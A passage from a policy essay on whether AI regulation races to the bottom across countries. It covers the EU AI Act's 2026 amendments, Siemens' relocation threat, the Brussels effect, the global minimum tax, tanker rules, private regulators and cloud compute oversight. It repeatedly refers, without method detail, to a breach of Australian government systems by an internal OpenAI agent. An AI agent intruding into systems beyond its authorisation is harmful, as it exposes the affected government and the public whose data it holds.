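The breach is evidence that harm from AI crosses borders, but not that regulatory arbitrage causes it. Nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI ran the agent in a particular place to avoid Australian law. The company is based in California, one of the few places with a safety law for frontier developers. An Australian rule on releasing models would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the agent.

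Many other harms stay in the place that has the lenient rule. Uber's fatal crash, for instance, happened in Arizona. Hiring software that treats applicants unfairly mostly harms people in the countries where employers use it. The fourth premise holds best for hacking, for models whose weights anyone can download, and for accidents large enough to affect several countries.

Spillover matters because a government that counts only its own residents undervalues a rule that also protects people abroad. Suppose a safety test costs a country's developers $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of expected harm, $60 million of it at home. Such a government would drop the test, because the country would save $100 million and lose $60 million of protection. People abroad would lose $240 million of protection.

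If developers abroad harm a country, a strict rule on its own developers costs money and prevents little of the harm. The country might well give up the rule, which is one way the fourth premise could lead to the fifth.

Australia seems to be moving in the opposite direction. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Since the breach, the government has had more reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has also argued that national standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors", according to The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. Parliament has not yet passed such a law, so this is evidence of political pressure, not of a stricter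 rule.

### Why the EU loosened the AI Act

The EU's digital omnibus on AI, amendments to the AI Act that have been in force since July 2026, is the best-documented case of a strict jurisdiction loosening its AI rules. The table compares the main changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) with the evidence that legislators feared companies would leave.

| Change | Reason the EU gave | Evidence of fear of relocation |
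|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed fields, such as hiring, start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Late standards and late national authorities | Weak |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | The same | Weak |
| Machinery comes under its own safety law instead of most of the AI Act | Overlap between the two laws | Some |
| Firms must support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it | Burden, especially on smaller firms | None found |
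| New bans cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Serious harm to women and children | Does not apply, as the law became stricter |

Companies had asked for a delay well before the EU proposed one. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, warning that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission did not agree to a general pause at the time.

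Four months later the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributed this to practical delays. Member states had been slow to name authorities, and firms had no technical standards showing them how to comply. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million and did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

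According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. A government worried about losing companies could use late standards as a pretext, but the high-risk rules would be hard to enforce without the standards, whatever the government's motive. None of the final regulation's 47 recitals mentions relocation.

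The machinery exemption may be a better example of a threat to move weakening safety rules. In April 2026 Roland Busch, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, said that most of its planned €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. According to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), he said, "I can't explain to my shareholders why I'm investing money" where rules hold the company back. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industrial AI from the EU's "straitjacket".

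Less than three weeks later, negotiators agreed to exempt machinery. The Commission's original proposal included no amendment to the EU's machinery law. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* describes how hard Germany pushed to limit the Act's reach over industry. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links the exemption to calls from Siemens and the Dutch company ASML.

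Fear of relocation is still hard to separate from ordinary lobbying about costs. Siemens also wanted to stop what it called "double regulation", since machinery already had its own safety law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry association, puts the saving for a typical small firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. Makers of medical devices also complained about overlapping laws, but negotiators left them out. That could mean that only a large manufacturer's threat to invest elsewhere worked, or that Germany cared more about machinery.

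Siemens had other reasons to invest in America. Markeviciute (2026), in *Can Europe keep its industrial champions in the AI era?*, takes the threat of losing industry seriously but also points to American tax cuts and tariffs. The investments that the White House credits to President Trump may already have been planned. Busch's complaint was partly about the Data Act, a separate law. Even if Siemens moved the investment, it would still have to comply with the AI Act when it sold the resulting products in Europe.

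The exemption is also narrower than it sounds, because the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The omnibus also left in force the safety duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, the rules a company like OpenAI would have most reason to escape.

Critics disagree about how much the EU conceded. In The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, a coalition of 127 civil society groups calls the wider package, which also covers privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real". The 16-month delay matters to someone rejected by hiring software in early 2027, but it is poor evidence for the fifth premise because the missing standards explain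 it well enough.

### Fear of a rival country

A government may also loosen its rules because it fears falling behind another country, even if no company could leave. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety oversight in return for a lead in AI. This trade makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

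Abiri disputes all three. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A lead gained by deregulating might therefore last only months, while the risks remain. If every country deregulates to get ahead, they all lose their safeguards without any of them keeping a lead, which is the mutual deregulation that the article's title refers to.

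Two of Abiri's examples show how competition may change rules before they take effect. Britain delayed its planned AI bill partly because ministers worried about scaring off investment. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules on generative AI, although no Chinese developer had to threaten to leave. The British case comes closer to the fifth premise. It also suggests that studies of existing laws miss part of competition's effect, because they leave out rules that governments never adopted.

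Abiri is less convincing on whether regulation slows innovation. Abiri cites evidence that financial firms in a British regulatory sandbox raised about 15% more money. But a sandbox gives chosen firms help from the regulator, so this is little evidence about the effects of a strict rule that applies to everyone. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

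The evidence that strict rules can burden innovation is stronger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the EU's data protection regulation led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. It estimated that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. A safety rule that caused similar losses would need large benefits to justify it.

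In a race to the bottom, the worry is that a government will weaken a safety rule only because developers could go elsewhere, even though it thinks the rule's benefits outweigh its burdens. Repealing a rule whose burdens outweigh its benefits is an improvement, even if a company's threat to leave prompted the repeal.

### Evidence from banks and factories

Economists have studied for decades whether firms move towards lenient rules, and in some industries they do. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) examined bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They compared each pair of countries' banking rules and allowed for other influences on lending. They found that banks sent more money to countries with fewer regulations than their own, and thought this could lead to a destructive race to the bottom.

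The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Lax rules alone did not attract much money. AI developers may behave similarly, since a country without safety rules is still a bad place for an expensive data centre if its courts or electricity supply are unreliable.

Research on pollution gives a mixed answer that depends on how easy it is to move.

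- *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) used American plant data from 1963 to 1992. Counties that failed federal air standards had to apply stricter rules, and the number of new plants in polluting industries fell there by 26% to 45%.
- *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) followed American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, this accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade.
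- *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American clean air law led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not favour developing countries.

A company that opens a factory in the next county keeps its customers, suppliers and legal system, so the large effect in the first study is unsurprising. Renting computers abroad to train a model may be more like this than like building a factory in another country, because the developer keeps its staff and markets.

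These studies test the third premise, that firms move. They don't show that strict governments then loosen their rules. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) finds evidence of the opposite in the United States, where air pollution from factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. The paper estimates that regulation became about twice as costly to polluters over that period, and that this explains most of the fall. American rules therefore became stricter even though some production had moved abroad.

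Pollution is an imperfect guide to AI, however. Voters can often see and smell dirty air, and much of the benefit of cleaning it up is local. A government that restrains an AI developer may be protecting mostly foreigners from an accident that has not happened yet. That is harder to justify to voters when the company is promising jobs.

### Whether strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread to places with lenient ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU, whose standards companies often follow worldwide. It is most likely when a large market has strict rules, regulators can enforce them, customers can't easily move, and making a separate version for that market costs more than using one version everywhere.

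Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change their products outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. They tentatively expected both for parts of the AI Act, and thought the de facto effect particularly likely for large American technology companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk.

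That prediction is still untested, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Apple and Meta have withheld features or models from Europe, so companies can sometimes treat the EU as a separate market.

Some governments have borrowed from the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. California and New York now require safety frameworks that resemble those in the EU's code, though all three may have copied what the leading developers were already doing voluntarily. If so, the EU deserves less credit for the spread of these frameworks.

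The Brussels effect and the race to the bottom can happen at the same time. A company may follow the EU's testing rules worldwide because it wants one version of its model, and still lobby Brussels to weaken them.

### Choosing among international bodies

Governments also take issues to whichever international body suits them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded in 2020 that this could help or hinder AI governance, and that powerful states are usually better at it. One example of the harm is that intellectual property talks were moved to another body despite developing countries' protests.

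Moving negotiations to a new forum can produce stronger rules, as happened with landmines. Talks under a United Nations weapons convention, where any state could block a decision, produced only limited restrictions in 1996. Canada and its allies then started separate negotiations, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China, which were among the countries that mattered most, did not sign.

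An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it excluded the countries with the leading developers. A weak agreement that includes everyone is no better. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China supported, was to meet again. A government that wants to avoid limits can point to such talks as proof that it is acting.

### Harmless difference and incoherence

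Different rules are coherent if together they cover every serious risk and do not defeat one another's aims. The inventorship rulings meet both conditions. Germany's highest civil court accepted wording from Thaler that the European Patent Office refused, but the German decision does not stop the European office from applying its own rule.

Small differences between safety laws, such as California's and New York's different schedules for reporting on internal risks, can be just as harmless. Overlapping rules are more trouble, as Siemens complained, but removing the overlap can create new inconsistencies. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, warned that moving every industry to its own law would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

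Copyright is one area where countries' rules do defeat one another's aims. A developer that trains a model in Japan and sells it in Britain can deprive British authors of some of the protection their parliament chose.

The Medicare breach exposed a gap in reporting rules that has little to do with differences between laws. California defines the incidents that a developer must report mostly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so it probably did not require a report of a breach that physically hurt nobody. Any report would have gone to a California agency, not to the Australian government. Even if Australia had copied California's law word for word, OpenAI might have had no duty under either law to warn Services Australia.

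## Ways to close the gaps between national rules

Governments have five main ways to stop firms from profiting by a move to a lenient country. They can adopt a single rule, agree on a minimum, attach conditions to market access, recognise one another's tests, or place duties on suppliers that developers can't easily do without. Moving is profitable only if s × G > M + L, and most of these measures change one term. A single rule removes G, the gain from a lenient law, and an agreed minimum caps it. Conditions on sales reduce s, the share of that gain a firm keeps after moving. Duties on suppliers raise M, the cost of moving, because the developer must find a supplier outside the system. Mutual recognition spares firms duplicate tests, but it can raise s if governments use it carelessly.

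### A single rule: patents

Countries have been negotiating common patent rules since 1883, but their treaties contain very little about who counts as an inventor. According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), the Paris Convention gives inventors the right to be named in the patent but leaves inventorship to national law. The Patent Cooperation Treaty and the Patent Law Treaty deal with forms, including how to write the inventor's name. The TRIPS Agreement takes over the Paris Convention's rule on naming inventors and adds no inventorship rule of its own.

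Delegates at a 1934 conference in London added the right to be named. They could not agree on a proposal to protect employee inventors and pay them fairly, so they left it out. Even the short provision that survived had some effect. Germany began basing the right to a patent on who invented rather than who applied, and it abolished the legal category of inventions by companies.

WIPO's members tried to go much further with the Substantive Patent Law Treaty, which they began negotiating in the early 2000s. The draft contained common rules on when an invention is new and inventive and how fully an applicant must describe it. The United States and Japan wanted to settle a few of these issues first. Brazil, Argentina and other developing countries refused to set aside subjects they cared about, such as public health, technology transfer and a duty to disclose the source of genetic material. WIPO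 put the talks on hold in 2006.

WIPO's members still disagree about whether its patent committee should work on common rules. Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), from an advocacy group for developing countries, quotes Brazil telling WIPO's General Assembly in July that the committee should "refrain from any normative work". The United States called harmonising patent laws part of the committee's "core mandate". According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025), some members agreed in November 2025 to confine the committee's next session to fact-finding, and one objected. WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for that session, in November 2026, accordingly listed an exchange among experts on AI inventorship and no draft rule.

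The two camps are close on whether a machine can be an inventor. India told the Assembly that inventors must be natural persons, which is also American law. A treaty clause saying so might attract few objections, but it would change little, since nearly every court that has ruled already agrees. Applicants care more about how much a human must contribute. A common rule on that would require the United States to give up its conception test, Germany to give up its looser test, or both to compromise.

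George and Walsh (2022), in *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law*, proposed that governments create a new right for AI-made inventions, called "AI-IP", which would avoid the word "inventor". It could last less than the usual 20 years if AI makes inventing faster, and the law could divide the reward among the system's developer, the person directing it and the owner of the training data. A treaty would set common principles, because a country that imports most of its inventions might otherwise refuse protection and make cheap copies. A specialist international court could hear disputes, so that companies could avoid a series of lawsuits like the more than 50 that Apple and Samsung fought over seven years.

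A new statute would solve Thaler's accession problem, since it could specify who owns a machine's invention. The need for the new right is less clear. George and Walsh themselves want governments to investigate first whether protection would produce useful inventions that would not otherwise appear. Companies have continued to invest in AI research without it, partly because they can often name a human as the inventor. The proposed treaty would face the same resistance as the one that stalled in 2006, because countries that import inventions would still expect to pay more than they gained.

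### An agreed minimum: the 15% tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. A country may still set a lower rate. But if a German group pays 5% on €100 million of profit in a tax haven, Germany can charge the missing 10%, or €10 million before any allowance for local staff and buildings. If the group's home country does not collect the difference, other countries where it operates can.

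The haven then has little reason to stay lenient, because the company pays 15% anyway and the only difference is which government gets the money. Ireland, where the normal rate is 12.5%, introduced a top-up to 15% for large groups in 2024. The United Arab Emirates and Bermuda adopted 15% taxes for such groups in 2025. Bermuda previously had no corporate income tax.

The United States is the agreement's weak point. President Trump disowned it in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries, by then nearly 150, agreed to exempt American-headquartered groups from the top-up taxes that governments charge on profits made in other countries. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, calculated differently. Much of the system survives, because American groups still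 owe the top-ups that countries such as Ireland charge on profits made there.

A minimum standard for AI safety, such as a common set of tests for frontier models, would be more vulnerable than the tax to an American exemption, because most leading developers are American. Germany can also collect a missing €10 million in tax afterwards, but no government can make up for a safety test that a foreign developer skipped before its model caused an accident.

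### Conditions on market access: oil tankers

Shipowners have long practised a kind of arbitrage by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, whose law then governs much of how the ships are built and run. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new oil tankers entering American waters to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew, and phased out older single-hulled ones by 2015. Owners could avoid the rule only by giving up the American market, which few wanted to do. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a similar requirement for tankers worldwide.

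Such conditions protect a country only from those who want to enter its market. In November 2002 the Prestige, an ageing single-hulled tanker registered in the Bahamas, broke up off north-west Spain and polluted a long stretch of coast. It was carrying fuel oil from the Baltic to Asia and was not bound for a Spanish port.

The EU AI Act uses market access in the same way, and such rules can spread beyond the EU through the Brussels effect. But no such condition could apply to the internal OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach, just as none could apply to the Prestige.

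### Mutual recognition: private regulators

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests instead of repeating them. This is safe only if the tests are about equally strict. Otherwise a developer can take its model to the most lenient tester and then sell it everywhere, which raises s to 1. Mutual recognition therefore needs an agreed minimum standard for the tests.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that licensed private companies regulate AI. The proposal responds to two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical tests, and the industry bodies that write technical standards do not answer to voters. A government would choose a result, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, license private companies to achieve it, and audit their performance. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies,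 which would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

A private regulator could obtain licences in several countries, and a government could accept tests that a regulator carried out abroad against a common standard. Developers would avoid repeating similar tests, and countries with few AI specialists could use expertise from elsewhere. Countries could still demand different results, though regulation might then cost more.

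No country has yet run such a market for frontier AI safety, but Europe's system for medical devices is similar in some ways. A manufacturer chooses and pays a private certifier that a member state has approved, and the certificate lets it sell the device throughout the EU. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV said the company had deceived it, but a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. The EU has since tightened its supervision of certifiers and made them carry out unannounced inspections.

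The case shows what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own inspector. Hadfield and Clark's answer is to have governments judge private regulators by their results. That could work for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough for governments to compare one regulator with another. The idea is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one could both report no accidents for years. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators, though that does not settle whether the idea is good.

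### Duties on suppliers: computing power

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and they often rent them from cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of customers' computing use, verify who the customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

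Suppliers can already use bills and basic data about their hardware to measure how much computing a customer uses, and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. But they can't check what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A supplier could therefore report a large training run that lacked a licence, but could not certify that the resulting model was safe.

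The American government made a start in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule, so there are no results to judge.

Heim and colleagues cite banks as a precedent, since international standards against money laundering require them to verify customers and keep records. The results are discouraging, as the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A frontier training run should be easier to spot than a criminal payment, because there are few such runs and each uses a vast number of chips, often for weeks. A developer might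 still try to hide one by splitting it among several suppliers.

Computing work can also move to places with less oversight, so Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries. Chinese developers, for example, have trained models in Southeast Asia. Foreign governments might also avoid American cloud companies if these reported on their customers. And some leading developers run their own data centres, so they are their own suppliers. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use as well, but a company reporting on itself is a weaker check than an outside supplier.

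### Matching the device to the connecting factor

| What decides whether the law applies | Device that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is established | Agreed minimum | A new head office then brings little relief |
| Where training takes place | Supplier duties, with an agreed minimum for suppliers | Training needs chips in any country, but the work can move between suppliers |
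| Where the developer sells or releases the model | Conditions on market access | The customers stay where they are |
| Where people use the output | Conditions on market access | The same, though regulators may not know that AI produced the output |
| Who supplies the computing power | Supplier duties | Few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Where an applicant files for a patent | A single rule, if any | The patent has no force abroad, so the gap does little harm |

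Mutual recognition is missing from the table because it doesn't close a gap by itself. It makes conditions on sales cheaper to meet, so a developer may decide to stay in a strict market.

Supplier duties could also give regulators some information about models that a company keeps for internal use, because the company still needs chips to train and run them.

### Whether early uniformity fixes a bad rule everywhere

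Countries that adopt a uniform rule early lose the benefits of experiment. If the rule is bad, they all make the same mistake and have no other rule to compare it with. George and Walsh consider a related objection, that nations would give up the freedom to make their own policy while AI's potential is still unclear. They reply that an agreement would prevent later uncertainty and disputes, and that this would justify the time and cost of negotiating it.

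This reply assumes that negotiators can write a rule that stays sensible for years, which is doubtful for AI inventions. WIPO's paper on inventorship, updated in August 2026, still contains the statement that "only narrow AI systems exist", meaning systems trained for specific tasks. The passage dates from 2023, and the committee has since requested updates only to other sections. It does no harm in a background paper, but the same assumption in a treaty could take years to remove. George and Walsh also suggest that once everyone has powerful AI tools, almost every invention might seem obvious, and patent law would need to be completely rethought.

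A better reply is that governments can make a common rule easy to change. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, which proved far too little. But its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without waiting for every country to ratify the change, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would phase out CFCs by 1996. Similarly, the European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk.

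Governments can also agree on a minimum instead of a complete rule. If the minimum turns out to be too weak, a country can add to it. This doesn't help if the minimum is expensive and useless, because every country has to keep it until they agree to change it.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Companies build their plans around a gap and then lobby to keep it, and harm may cross borders in the meantime. The case against adopting uniform rules early is therefore strongest for inventorship, where different rules do little damage and AI may soon change what a good rule would be. It is much weaker for a duty to warn a foreign government promptly when an AI system breaks into its computers, because governments can agree on that duty without predicting what AI will be able to do.
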